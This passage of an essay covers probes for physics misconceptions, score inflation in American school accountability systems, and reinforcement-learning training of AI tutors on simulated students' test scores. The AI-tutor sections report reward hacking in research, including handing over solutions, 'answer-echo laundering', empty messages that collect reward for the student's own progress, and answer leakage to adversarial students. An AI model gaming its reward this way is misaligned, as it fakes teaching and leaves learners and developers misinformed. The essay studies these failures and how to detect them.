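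Their calibration also differs. Ruth's average confidence is 50%, so her bias is 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10. Colin's is 78%, so his bias is 0.78 − 0.40 = +0.38. Ruth needs an explanation of what she hasn't learned, while Colin needs to hear why objects don't store force. A clear lecture might help Ruth but not Colin.

The table gives only likely explanations. *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* warns that confidence alone can't establish whether a wrong answer comes from a misconception or a gap in knowledge. Some people say they are 90% sure of nearly everything. The evaluator also has to decide where "high" confidence begins, and moving the threshold from 60% to 80% will reclassify some misconceptions as gaps.

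Another difficulty with listing reasons is that a learner may recognise a good reason they could never have produced. In *Proposal of an enriched three-tier test to assess learning risks in students* (2014), students develop their own answer in the second tier. The test also includes a category for students who have the knowledge they need but fail to identify the correct option. Students' own answers give more information than a choice from a list, but someone has to grade the reasoning, with all the problems of grading teach-back.

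### Fragments or theories

The education researcher Andrea diSessa thinks, in Muller and Sharma's summary, that learners have fragments of knowledge that they put together into an explanation when they need one. He disagrees with the view suggested by the label "misconception", that a beginner like Colin has a theory of stored force and applies it wherever it fits. A learner might know that effort makes things move and that most effects fade, and combine the two when asked about a ball. The learner would then have made up the "stored force" during the test. Asked about a sledge or a satellite, the same learner might combine other fragments and give a different answer.

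Two observations fit diSessa's account. Students' answers depend heavily on the setting of a question, and students learn the scientific view gradually, whereas one might expect someone with a single wrong theory to give it up all at once. Researchers who think beginners' ideas are coherent point out that many of these ideas resemble old scientific theories. The stored force, for example, is much like impetus, which medieval scholars used to explain why a thrown stone keeps moving.

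The two accounts make different predictions about repeated questions. Suppose that on each of four questions, 60% of learners choose the stored-force answer. If 60% of them hold a stable theory, about 60% will choose it all four times. If every learner has a 60% chance of putting that answer together on each question, only

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

will do so. A single question can't tell these situations apart, so a probe needs several questions with different settings before anyone can say that a learner "has" a misconception.

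Muller and Sharma mention this debate but focus on how to make better videos. That focus is also reasonable for anyone who uses probes to compare explanations, because the refutation and dialogue videos worked for beginners whether they already had a theory or put one together when they saw the question. An evaluator only needs to know that a particular wrong answer is common and that one explanation makes it less common.

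The reply is weaker when a teacher or an AI tutor uses a probe to diagnose one person. If diSessa is right, a tutor that concludes from one answer that Colin believes in stored force may spend ten minutes correcting an idea he would not have used on the next question.

### An AI explanation that is slightly wrong

Suppose that a pupil asks a chatbot to explain the thrown ball in everyday language, and it replies:

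> Your hand gives the ball a burst of force, and the ball carries that force upwards. Gravity steadily uses it up. At the top there is none left, so the ball stops for a moment and then falls.

This explanation is easy to follow and describes the visible motion correctly. Current AI models get most conceptual physics questions right, so they would rarely choose this answer on a test, but a model could still write something like it when simplifying. A pupil who believed it could still correctly answer that the ball slows as it rises, stops for an instant and speeds up as it falls. Only a question about the forces, or about the pupil's reasons, would reveal the misconception.

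The evaluator needs a comparison group too, since many pupils will have believed in a fading force before they asked. If 60% of pupils show the misconception without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation has probably spread it. If the figure is 60% in both groups, the explanation may still have done harm by making pupils surer of an idea they already had. The evaluator can check for this by recording pupils' confidence in their answers. Muller and Sharma describe a typical student who gives the same wrong answer before and after watching a correct video, but whose confidence rises from 5 to 6 out of 7.

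Having a language model write the probes would save time, but it should not be the same model that wrote the explanation. A model that fails to detect its own mistake may mark the mistaken answer as correct. Tufino and colleagues found that language models' errors on a concept inventory differ from students' errors, so the wrong answers a model writes still have to be tried on people to see whether they are tempting.

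### Refuting only the misconceptions on the list

An explainer that knows which misconceptions a probe covers can refute those and ignore the rest. Muller's videos dealt with five, including the belief that a steady speed requires an unbalanced force. A chatbot with that list might write:

> Forget the idea that moving things need a push. Once something is moving, there is no force in the direction it moves.

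The first sentence refutes the misconception. The second is true of a rising ball but not of moving objects in general. A pupil who remembers the second sentence will do well on questions about rising balls, pucks gliding on smooth ice and drifting capsules, so the evaluator will record the misconception as corrected.

A question about a lift rising at a steady speed would give a different result. Ignoring friction, the cable pulls up as hard as gravity pulls down. A pupil with the original misconception will say the cable pulls harder, because the lift is going up. One who has learned the chatbot's rule may say the cable doesn't pull at all. If the answer options include both mistakes, the evaluator can see whether the explanation has replaced one wrong idea with another.

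Refutations can also leave the misconception in place. Muller, Bewes and colleagues cite research in which some students found support for their misconceptions in written refutations, either because the refutation wasn't direct enough or because they lacked the reading skills to follow it. A chatbot that describes a mistake vividly and corrects it in half a sentence might have the same effect.

Whoever writes the probe should therefore include questions on neighbouring ideas and hide them from the explainer. Adding a blank line for "another reason" to every question also helps, because a list of known misconceptions can't include one that the explanation has just created. If several pupils write there that moving things have no force on them, the evaluator should check whether they got that idea from the explanation.

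## What happened when schools were rewarded for test scores

Schools provide the best evidence of what explainers do when their rewards depend on a test. For decades, American states and cities have rewarded or punished teachers and schools based on pupils' scores, and researchers have checked some of those scores against other tests.

The more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem in the 1970s, and it is now called Campbell's law. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) applies the law to school tests. It doesn't treat the law as a reason to give up on rewards, because a reward can do more good than harm even if it distorts the scores.

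### How a score can rise faster than knowledge

A test covers only a sample of a subject. In Education Week (2008), the education researcher Daniel Koretz compared a test to a political poll. A pollster can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand, but not if a candidate finds out who the thousand are and campaigns only among them.

Suppose a subject consists of ten equally important skills and the test covers four. A teacher spends ten hours on each skill, and pupils can then answer 60% of questions on any of them. Each hour added to or taken from a skill raises or lowers that figure by 3 points. When the school starts paying the teacher for scores, the teacher takes four hours from each of the six untested skills and divides these 24 hours equally among the tested ones. Another teacher keeps the original lessons and spends 24 extra hours on the tested skills.

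| Teaching time | Tested skills (the score) | Untested skills | All ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours on each skill | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 24 hours moved to tested skills | 78% | 48% | 60% |
| 24 hours added to tested skills | 78% | 60% | 67.2% |

Before the reward, the score accurately reflects how well pupils know the whole subject. Afterwards, it rises by 18 points in both classes, although the first class knows no more than before and the second has improved by 7.2 points. Score inflation, the rise beyond what pupils learned, is 18 points in the first class and 10.8 in the second. Scores can therefore be inflated even when pupils have learned more.

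Koretz and Béguin explain inflation by comparing how much a skill counts towards the score with how much it matters for the conclusion people draw from the score. Here each tested skill makes up 25% of the score but only 10% of the subject. For simple averages like these,

inflation = sum over all skills of (share of score − share of subject) × change in skill

For the teacher who moved the hours, this gives

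4 × (0.25 − 0.10) × 18 + 6 × (0 − 0.10) × (−12) = 10.8 + 7.2 = 18

The teacher in this example has done nothing dishonest, and may even believe that the authorities care most about the tested skills.

### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Koretz and Béguin call this shift of time and effort "reallocation". Pupils do get better at the tested skills, but those skills no longer represent the untested ones. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) cites survey evidence that primary teachers in Kentucky changed how much time they spent on mathematics and science to match the subjects the state tested in each grade.

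Coaching focuses on details of the test that don't matter to the subject. Koretz and Béguin found an example in a book that prepared pupils for a Massachusetts test. Questions about right-angled triangles usually had whole-number answers, so the book advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who knows these ratios can double the first to find the long side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 6 and 8. If the short sides are 4 and 6, the long side is about 7.2 and neither ratio helps. Unlike reallocation, coaching makes the score misleading even about the skills the test covers.

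Cheating can raise a score without any teaching. In a 2003 study of Chicago schools, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes with suspicious runs of identical answers and sudden gains that disappeared the next year. They estimated that teachers or administrators tampered with the results of roughly 5% of primary classes each year. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes one opportunity to tamper, when staff "cleaned" the answer sheets after the test by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers. Small changes in incentives strongly affected how often staff cheated.

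An evaluator needs a different check for each practice. A new kind of triangle question can expose coaching, but the evaluator needs questions on other topics to find out whether the teacher has dropped one. Neither check will reliably catch a teacher who changes students' answers.

### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district. The district had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where teachers had no reason to prepare pupils for it.

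Scores were in years and months of schooling, with ten months to a year, and 3.7 was the national average for third-graders at that time of year. These are the mathematics results for the median school:

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

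Official scores fell in 1987 and then recovered, but by 1990 schools were four months behind their own 1986 result on the old test. The old test also used older national averages, which made its scores look better. With newer averages, the median school scored 3.7 on the old test, six months below its official result.

About 750 pupils took both the official test and the old one in 1990. The median pupil's mathematics score was at the 67th percentile nationally on the official test, but at the 51st on the old one.

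The gap probably wasn't caused by pupils trying less hard on a test that didn't count, or by their having memorised particular questions on the official test. Koretz and colleagues gave another group a second version of the official test, also with no consequences, and these pupils scored within one month of schooling, or two percentile points, of their official results. Practice from the official test could still have hidden a small effect of either effort or memorisation.

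The results for reading were less consistent. Scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the evidence for score inflation is thin, and points out that this study names neither the district nor its tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn, fearing political trouble if identified. The objection is still fair, because readers can't check how far the two tests covered the same mathematics. Some of the gap could come from a curriculum change that the district wanted for other reasons.

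### Kentucky and Chicago

Later studies used tests that anyone could look up. In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding and penalising schools for results on a new state test, which asked pupils for more than multiple-choice answers. Koretz and Barron (1999) explain in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* that policymakers hoped such tests would avoid score inflation.

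Koretz and Barron compared the gains with Kentucky's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that few teachers prepare pupils for. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but hardly changed on the national one. In mathematics, gains over four years were roughly four times as large on the state test as on the national test.

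The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, but Kentucky's teachers also doubted the gains. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Replacing multiple-choice questions with harder tasks doesn't prevent score inflation if teachers can still predict the tasks.

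In Chicago, the rewards and penalties applied to pupils as well as schools. From 1996–97, pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national average in reading, and its staff could lose their jobs if it didn't improve.

Jacob compared Chicago's scores with their earlier trend and with scores in other midwestern cities that had no such policy. He estimated that the policy raised scores on the Iowa test by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. Chicago's pupils also took a state test in a similar format, which didn't count towards these decisions. Scores on that test showed no comparable jump, although the eighth-grade trend changed somewhat. State scores kept rising as they had before, so pupils may not have lost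 other skills.

Jacob also compared how different cohorts answered identical questions on the Iowa test. In mathematics, pupils in 1998 scored 3.9 percentage points higher on basic skills, such as arithmetic, than pupils in 1994 and 1996. On more complex skills, such as estimating and solving word problems, they scored only 1.7 points higher. The Iowa test emphasised basic skills more than the state test did, so one would expect this pattern from reallocation.

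In reading, the gains were similar for all types of question but larger towards the end of the test. After Jacob allowed for difficulty, pupils improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 on the last fifth, which suggests that they kept trying for longer. Greater effort makes the rise in scores a poor measure of learning, but the scores from after the rewards began may be more accurate than the earlier ones, because pupils who give up early don't show all they know.

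Scores in mathematics and reading rose two to four times as much as scores in science and social studies, which didn't count. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which often kept those pupils' scores out of the official results. Cheating increased too, but Jacob reports that it could explain only an extremely small part of the gains.

State tests have continued to show more progress than the national test, though the gap is smaller than it was in Kentucky. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that between 2009 and 2024, state tests overstated progress relative to the national test by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Score inflation may not explain the whole gap, since the tests differ in content.

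### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

A rise in scores may also disappear when pupils need the knowledge later. This is hard to study at most universities, because students choose their professors, professors mark their own exams, and students who struggle can drop the subject. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied the introductory calculus course at the US Air Force Academy, which had none of these problems. It used records for 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

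The academy assigned students to professors at random, after spreading women and recruited athletes evenly across classes. Every calculus class had the same syllabus and exams, and no professor gave separate quizzes or assignments. One professor marked the same question for all students, so a generous professor couldn't raise the grades of only his or her own class. Students then had to take later courses that relied on calculus, such as aeronautics, even if they planned to study history.

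Carrell and West checked whether some professors had been given stronger students by looking for a link between students' calculus grades and the professors they had in later courses, who could not have affected those grades. They found no link.

A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average at raising scores in the course raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors' effects on students' results in later courses varied by about as much, but the professors who did well on one measure were generally not those who did well on the other. Carrell and West's estimates imply a correlation of about −0.15 between the two effects, though it could easily be zero or positive.

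That only weakly supports their conclusion that professors who raise current scores harm later achievement. The results for teaching experience are more convincing. Professors with more than three years of experience ranked 0.79 standard deviations lower than less experienced colleagues for their effect on calculus scores and 0.66 higher for their effect on later courses. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But these are differences between professors, and for an individual student they amount to at most about 0.04 standard deviations in a course score.

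Professors with better student evaluations tended to raise scores in their own calculus courses, but their students tended to do worse in later courses. The professor who ranked last for results in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for calculus scores.

All the professors received a copy of the exam in advance. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught mostly what it covered, while others taught the subject more broadly. But they also suggest that students with disappointing calculus grades may have worked harder afterwards, in which case the experienced professors may not have taught any better. The study didn't compare professors rewarded for scores with professors who weren't, so it shows how a course exam can miss lasting learning, but not how much a reward makes this worse.

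### Teachers who raised scores and adult earnings

Other evidence suggests that test scores can be a useful measure of good teaching. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) linked the school records of about 2.5 million children in a large American district to tax records. Pupils whose teachers were better at raising test scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. One year with a teacher who was one standard deviation better at this raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%.

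These pupils might have done better anyway, for example because richer families got the better teachers. To check this, Chetty and colleagues looked at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. When a teacher who was good at raising scores arrived, scores rose in that grade, and its pupils were later more likely to attend college.

Most of the teachers' effect on test scores faded within a few years, but their pupils still benefited as adults. So we can't tell from a later drop in scores alone whether the teaching had lasting value. In *Cramming*, Gilraine and Penney (2021) studied pupils who could retake an exam soon after failing it. They found that test-focused teaching raised these pupils' scores, but much of the gain faded.

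The findings are easier to reconcile given that teachers can raise scores in different ways. In the example with ten skills, a teacher who explains everything better might raise every skill by 5 points, which would also raise the score by 5. The teacher who moved hours to the tested skills raised the score by 18 without raising total knowledge. When nobody is paid for scores, most differences between teachers may come from how well they teach all ten skills, in which case the score is a good guide to who teaches well. Chetty and colleagues studied teachers whose pay and jobs mostly did not depend on their pupils' score gains, and warned that rewards could make those gains less informative.

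Researchers could test this explanation by following pupils taught before and after a district starts rewarding teachers for scores. If the explanation is right, a given rise in scores should predict a smaller rise in later earnings once the rewards begin.

Even then, the scores would probably contain some information. States whose scores rose faster on their own tests also tended to improve more on the national test. Reardon and colleagues estimate that this correlation has been about 0.47 since 2009, and it may be higher if the state results contain more random error than they assumed.

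### Audit tests and hidden questions

An audit test covers the same subject as the rewarded test but has few or no consequences, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. If scores rise much more on the rewarded test than on the audit test, some of the rise is probably inflation. The old test in the 1991 study, the national test in Kentucky and the state test in Chicago were all audit tests.

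Suitable audit tests are often unavailable. The national test covers only three grades and doesn't take place every year. Pupils may not try hard on an audit test, and its scores are usually on a different scale. The national test also uses a sample of pupils, so its results for a state contain a lot of random error. Reardon and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation in states' two-year trends on the national test reflects real differences.

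Koretz and Béguin propose hiding audit questions inside the rewarded test instead. Some would cover topics the test normally leaves out, to detect reallocation. Others would cover a commonly tested topic in an unusual style, like the triangle with sides of 4 and 6, to detect coaching. Pupils can't tell which questions are audits, so they should try equally hard on all of them.

Audit questions may be harder than the usual ones, so the evaluator needs to compare schools under pressure with similar schools that are not. Suppose pupils in schools under pressure get 78% of the usual questions right and 60% of the audit questions, a gap of 18 points. In the other schools, the figures are 62% and 58%, a gap of 4 points. The best estimate of score inflation on the usual questions is then 18 − 4 = 14 points.

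Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) tried using hidden questions to detect score inflation on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had found it. According to *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, the questions worked as expected in many of the trials, even though the design made inflation harder to detect.

Hidden questions take up testing time, so a test can't include many. If each pupil answers four, and has a 50% chance on each, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) for one pupil's percentage is

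√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.25

or 25 percentage points, which is useless for judging an individual. For a school with 400 pupils it is 1.25 points, provided that their answers are independent. In practice it would be larger, because pupils in the same school have had the same lessons.

The questions also have to stay unfamiliar because, as with the Force Concept Inventory, they lose their value once teachers know them. Someone therefore has to keep writing and trying out new ones. Test developers often repeat styles of question to make scores easier to compare from year to year, so more varied questions would make those comparisons less precise.

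Carrell and West describe a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to replace every question each time the test is given and pay teachers according to how their pupils rank against similar pupils. New questions would stop teachers from drilling old answers. But if the new questions covered the same four skills, teachers would still have a reason to neglect the other six.

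## AI tutors trained to raise a student's test score

A teacher who earns more when scores rise still has other reasons to teach well, such as pride in the job or concern for the pupils. But developers can train an AI tutor directly on a student's test score, so it may have no other incentive to teach well.

### The training loop

Testing people after thousands of practice lessons would be slow and expensive, so a second AI model usually plays the student. Training then repeats these steps:

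1. The tutor and the simulated student discuss a problem.
2. The student takes a test.
3. The student's score, sometimes with deductions, becomes the tutor's reward.
4. After several conversations about the same problem, an algorithm adjusts the tutor. It makes the tutor more likely to write what it wrote in conversations that earned more than the group's average, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

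Training an AI tutor to raise a student's test score is reinforcement learning, as in Wen's experiment, but the reward is the score instead of people's approval. This should avoid rewarding explanations that people merely like. However, the tutor can also raise the score through handover, which means giving the student the solution, either outright or by leaving only a trivial step.

### TutorRL and the repeated problem

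In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used their TutorRL method to train a small language model to tutor another small model in mathematics. After each conversation, the student model tries the same problem again several times with the whole conversation still in view, so it can copy the answer if the tutor has written it. The repeated question in the Eedi trial had the same weakness.

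To make handover less profitable, AI judges read each conversation. If any judge finds that the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful in some other way, the researchers subtract a penalty, λ:

reward = share of the student's answers that are correct − λ × (1 if a judge objects, 0 if none does)

Suppose the student gets 95% of its attempts right after a handover and 55% after good hints. With no penalty, handover earns 0.95 and hints earn 0.55. A penalty of 0.3 on handover still leaves it ahead, at 0.65. A penalty of 0.75 reduces it to 0.20, so hints become the better choice. The penalty has to be larger than the 0.40 gap between handover and hints, which will vary from problem to problem. If the penalty is too large, the tutor may withhold help that a struggling student needs.

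The researchers tried several penalties and tested the resulting tutors on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

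Training without a penalty for giving away solutions roughly tripled both the student's improvement and how often the tutor gave the solution away. Judged by success rates alone, the best tutor was one that gave away nine solutions in ten. Tutors trained with a low penalty also found ways to give away part of the solution, such as asking "2+3=?" when that sum was the only step left.

The smaller improvements in the lower rows could come from better teaching or from hints that stop just short of what the judges object to. A retest on the same problem can't show which. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a later test of transfer, and that they had not tried their tutors with real students.

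### EDUARDO and the hidden tutor

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead of searching for the right penalty. They call their method EDUARDO. It tests the student on a variant of the problem that the tutor never discusses:

1. In the pre-test, the student tries the variant 16 times without help.
2. The tutor and student discuss the original problem, with at most 11 messages from the tutor.
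3. In the post-test, the student tries the variant another 16 times. It can see its own messages from the conversation, but the word "(hidden)" replaces each of the tutor's.

The test resembles an exam where pupils may bring their own notes but not the textbook. One original problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its variant asks the same about 34,034, for which the answer is 50. A student that has written down how to find the factors can reuse the method, but one that has only copied "53" into its messages gains nothing from it.

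Even when its words are hidden, a tutor can still exploit the reward by stating the solution and asking the student to repeat it, which puts the solution in the student's notes. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development and called it "answer-echo laundering". Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for progress the student made by itself.

The researchers therefore added two conditions, called gates, that a conversation must meet to earn a positive reward. An AI judge votes three times on whether the conversation meets each one.

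The correctness gate rejects a conversation if the tutor says something false, confirms a mistake or leaves one uncorrected. It also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates words for the student to repeat or never engages with the problem.

The handover gate rejects a tutor that gives the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. Putting the key step in a question doesn't avoid rejection, because "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x.

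### Calculating the reward

The reward is the student's normalized gain, with a deduction if the tutor writes too much. If the conversation fails either gate, the reward is −0.2, however well the student does. For a student who improves,

reward = gain × length factor, if the conversation passes both gates

reward = −0.2, if it fails either gate

If the student does worse on the post-test and the conversation passes both gates, the reward is simply the fall in the score.

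Suppose that the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and 10 of 16 afterwards. The scores are 0.25 and 0.625, so

gain = (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5

The tutor may use 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per message without losing anything. If every message has 225, which is half as many again, the length factor is

1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8

and the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. There is a separate allowance for the tutor's private reasoning, which this example assumes it has not exceeded. If the tutor had handed over the solution, it would have received −0.2 for the same test result.

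Macina and colleagues argue that this penalty doesn't need careful balancing, because handover no longer raises the score. They used the same settings to train tutors of four sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A typical training run took 10 to 12 hours and included about 25,600 conversations.

### The same gain with more handover

The researchers retrained the smallest tutor with one part of the method removed at a time to find out what each part contributed. They tested each version on 494 new problems.

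| Version | Student's gain | Conversations with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% |
| No gates | +0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the original problem | +0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words left visible | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) |

The gains were practically the same, given a margin of error of about 0.04 on each, so a developer could not have told the two tutors apart by test scores alone. But the tutor without gates gave students the solution about twice as often as the one with the full method.

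The test did not detect this difference because the simulated student improved by about 0.24 whether it worked out a solution or copied one. In both cases, the student's messages could contain steps for it to follow on the variant. Some of the improvement came from the student's own attempts, regardless of what the tutor did. Even an untrained tutor that handed over the solution in 93% of conversations produced a gain of 0.14.

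This also explains why training without gates didn't remove handover. The algorithm compares each conversation's reward with the group's average, so it can't discourage something that makes no difference to the reward. Take four conversations with made-up gains and no deductions for length:

| Conversation | Gain | Compared with average, no gates | Reward with gates | Compared with average, with gates |
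|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good teaching | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Handover that raises the score | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| Weak teaching | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| Handover that hardly helps | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.25 |

Without gates, training encourages one handover and discourages the other equally strongly, so overall it doesn't change how often the tutor makes handovers. With gates, training discourages both.

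The version that tested the student on the original problem still had its gates, but its tutor gave away the answer more often than the full method's did. This is probably because copying the answer could again raise the student's score, so the tutor had more to gain from getting an answer past the judge.

These comparisons have serious limits because Macina and colleagues used one model size and trained each version only once, from one random starting point ("seed"). The margins of error account for luck in the choice of problems but not in training, so another run might give somewhat different rates of handover.

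The 13% for the version with visible words is probably too low. In 27% of its turns, the tutor used up its allowance on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message, which can't hand anything over. About 40% of its conversations were also cut off by the length limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether hiding the tutor's words reduces handover.

This problem was even worse for the untrained tutor, 70% of whose messages were empty, so its handover rate of 17% is not a fair baseline. We therefore can't tell whether training without gates increased handover or failed to reduce it.

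Some evidence suggests that the full method produced better teaching. A separate AI model, built to score teaching quality, compared each tutor's next message with what a human teacher had written at the same point in a conversation. It scored the fully trained tutor's message higher than the teacher's 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the version without gates. On a second set of conversations, from Eedi, the version without gates did slightly better, at 74.0% compared with 72.4%.

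The measured rate of handover also depends on how handover is defined. In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, TutorRL tutors trained with a penalty handed over the solution in at most about 25% of conversations. Macina and colleagues found handover in 83% of conversations with the TutorRL model they tested. Their stricter definition, which counts leading questions as handover, probably accounts for much of the difference.

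### Why independent work disappeared

Macina and colleagues also compared the largest tutor's teaching before and after training, using scenes from real tutoring sessions and a different simulated student. An AI judge sorted the tutor's moves into 13 types. Explaining fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and giving answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected from the gates. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%.

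Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the reward had no bonus for them. They probably raised the student's score because the student's justification stayed visible during the post-test, while the tutor's messages did not. In this case, the reward favoured a practice that many human tutors would also recommend.

Setting independent work, however, fell to 0%. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage alone, but the benefit comes over several problems. Each of EDUARDO's training conversations covered only one problem, and the test came straight afterwards. Letting the student work alone used up part of a short conversation, and the tutor received no reward for the student's later success.

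This resembles the teacher who took hours away from untested skills, except that the tutor neglected the student's future work rather than a topic. An evaluator could detect this neglect by giving the student an audit test a week later, with several problems and no tutor.

Developers could lengthen the training conversations to cover several problems, but they can't give this simulated student a meaningful test of memory. Talking to the tutor doesn't change the student model. Its "learning" consists entirely of the text in its context, and if the researchers removed its own messages too, it would perform just as it did on the pre-test. Human learners remember some things and forget others, and a tutor trained this way gets no practice at helping them remember.

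### Students that learn too easily

A simulated student can also mislead a tutor by responding to teaching in ways that people don't. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how useful a simulated student is. Fidelity is how closely its unaided answers match those of a particular real student, including the mistakes. Responsiveness is how often it corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's advice.

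StudentSim was built from records of chess games, English essays and mathematics answers. For chess, its developers first trained a model on the moves of 100 players, then trained a separate copy of it to imitate each of 30 others. They compared these copies with GPT-5.4, which they asked to play the part of each player, and with Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves but can't read advice.

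| Simulated player | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

StudentSim predicted the real player's move 51% of the time. When given advice about a player's mistake, it switched to the chess engine's recommended move 91% of the time.

If the student used in training has low fidelity, the tutor may practise correcting mistakes that its future students won't make. Some responsiveness is necessary, since a tutor can't learn anything from a student that ignores it. But a student that learns too easily makes it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones.

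Suppose 30% of real beginners find the right move after a one-line tip and 60% find it after three guiding questions. If the simulated student finds it 90% of the time either way, training won't favour the questions. If the reward is also higher for short messages, as EDUARDO's is, the tutor will learn to give the tip, which helps half as many real beginners.

StudentSim's measure of responsiveness counts every switch to the recommended move as a success, so it can't detect a simulated student that follows advice too readily. A simulated student that always obeyed would get a perfect score. A language model wrote the chess advice for the study, and the real players never saw it, so nobody knows how many of them would have switched moves. A better measure would compare the simulated student's rate of improvement with that of real learners who had read the same advice.

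*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists five common faults of simulated students, all of which make the tutor look better than it is. They include learning unrealistically, pretending to be confused, and knowing more than the student is supposed to know.

Simulated students in training also tend to cooperate, and tutors that withhold answers from ordinary students may still give them to persistent ones. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* that a TutorRL model gave the answer in 17% of conversations with a simulated student told to get it, but in 83% with one trained to get it.

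### A chess tutor trained with StudentSim

Yang and colleagues then used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. The tutor earned a reward when its advice led the simulated student to a better move. They trained a second tutor with GPT-5.4 as the student and kept a third without this training. Competitive chess players rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it:

| Tutor | Replies with no misleading error | Teaching quality (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
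|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Practice with GPT-5.4 seems to have made the tutor slightly less accurate, but each tutor received only 74 ratings, and these two figures differ by just three. StudentSim's lead in accuracy is much larger.

Yang and colleagues attribute the better results to StudentSim, but only its tutor was trained with a penalty for misdescribing the board and a bonus for using the intended teaching style. The penalty could explain much of the gain in accuracy, and the bonus could explain the better fit to the student. The researchers built both from StudentSim's internal representations and argue that GPT-5.4 offers no access to anything similar. That may be a good practical reason to use StudentSim, but it doesn't show that a more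 realistic student produced the better tutor. Training a tutor with StudentSim but without the penalty or bonus would help to test that.

The ratings are expert opinions of the advice, and the study didn't test whether chess players improved after reading it.

### Evidence from human learners

None of the experiments with TutorRL, EDUARDO or StudentSim measured human learning. Of the 88 studies of AI tutoring that Adak and colleagues examined, only ten measured what people learned, and just one of those tested transfer or delayed memory. Many of the other studies had different aims, such as building a better simulated student, so they shouldn't all be counted as failures. Still, there is little evidence on whether a tutor that earns a higher reward in training also teaches people more.

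Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month trial in high schools that comes close to testing a tutor trained to raise test scores. An AI tutor helped students while reinforcement learning chose the order and difficulty of their practice problems. These students did better on a final exam taken without help than students who had the problems in a fixed order. This is encouraging, because the exam measured what students could do alone. But the reinforcement learning chose only the problems, not the explanations, so the trial doesn't show that such training makes a tutor better at explaining.

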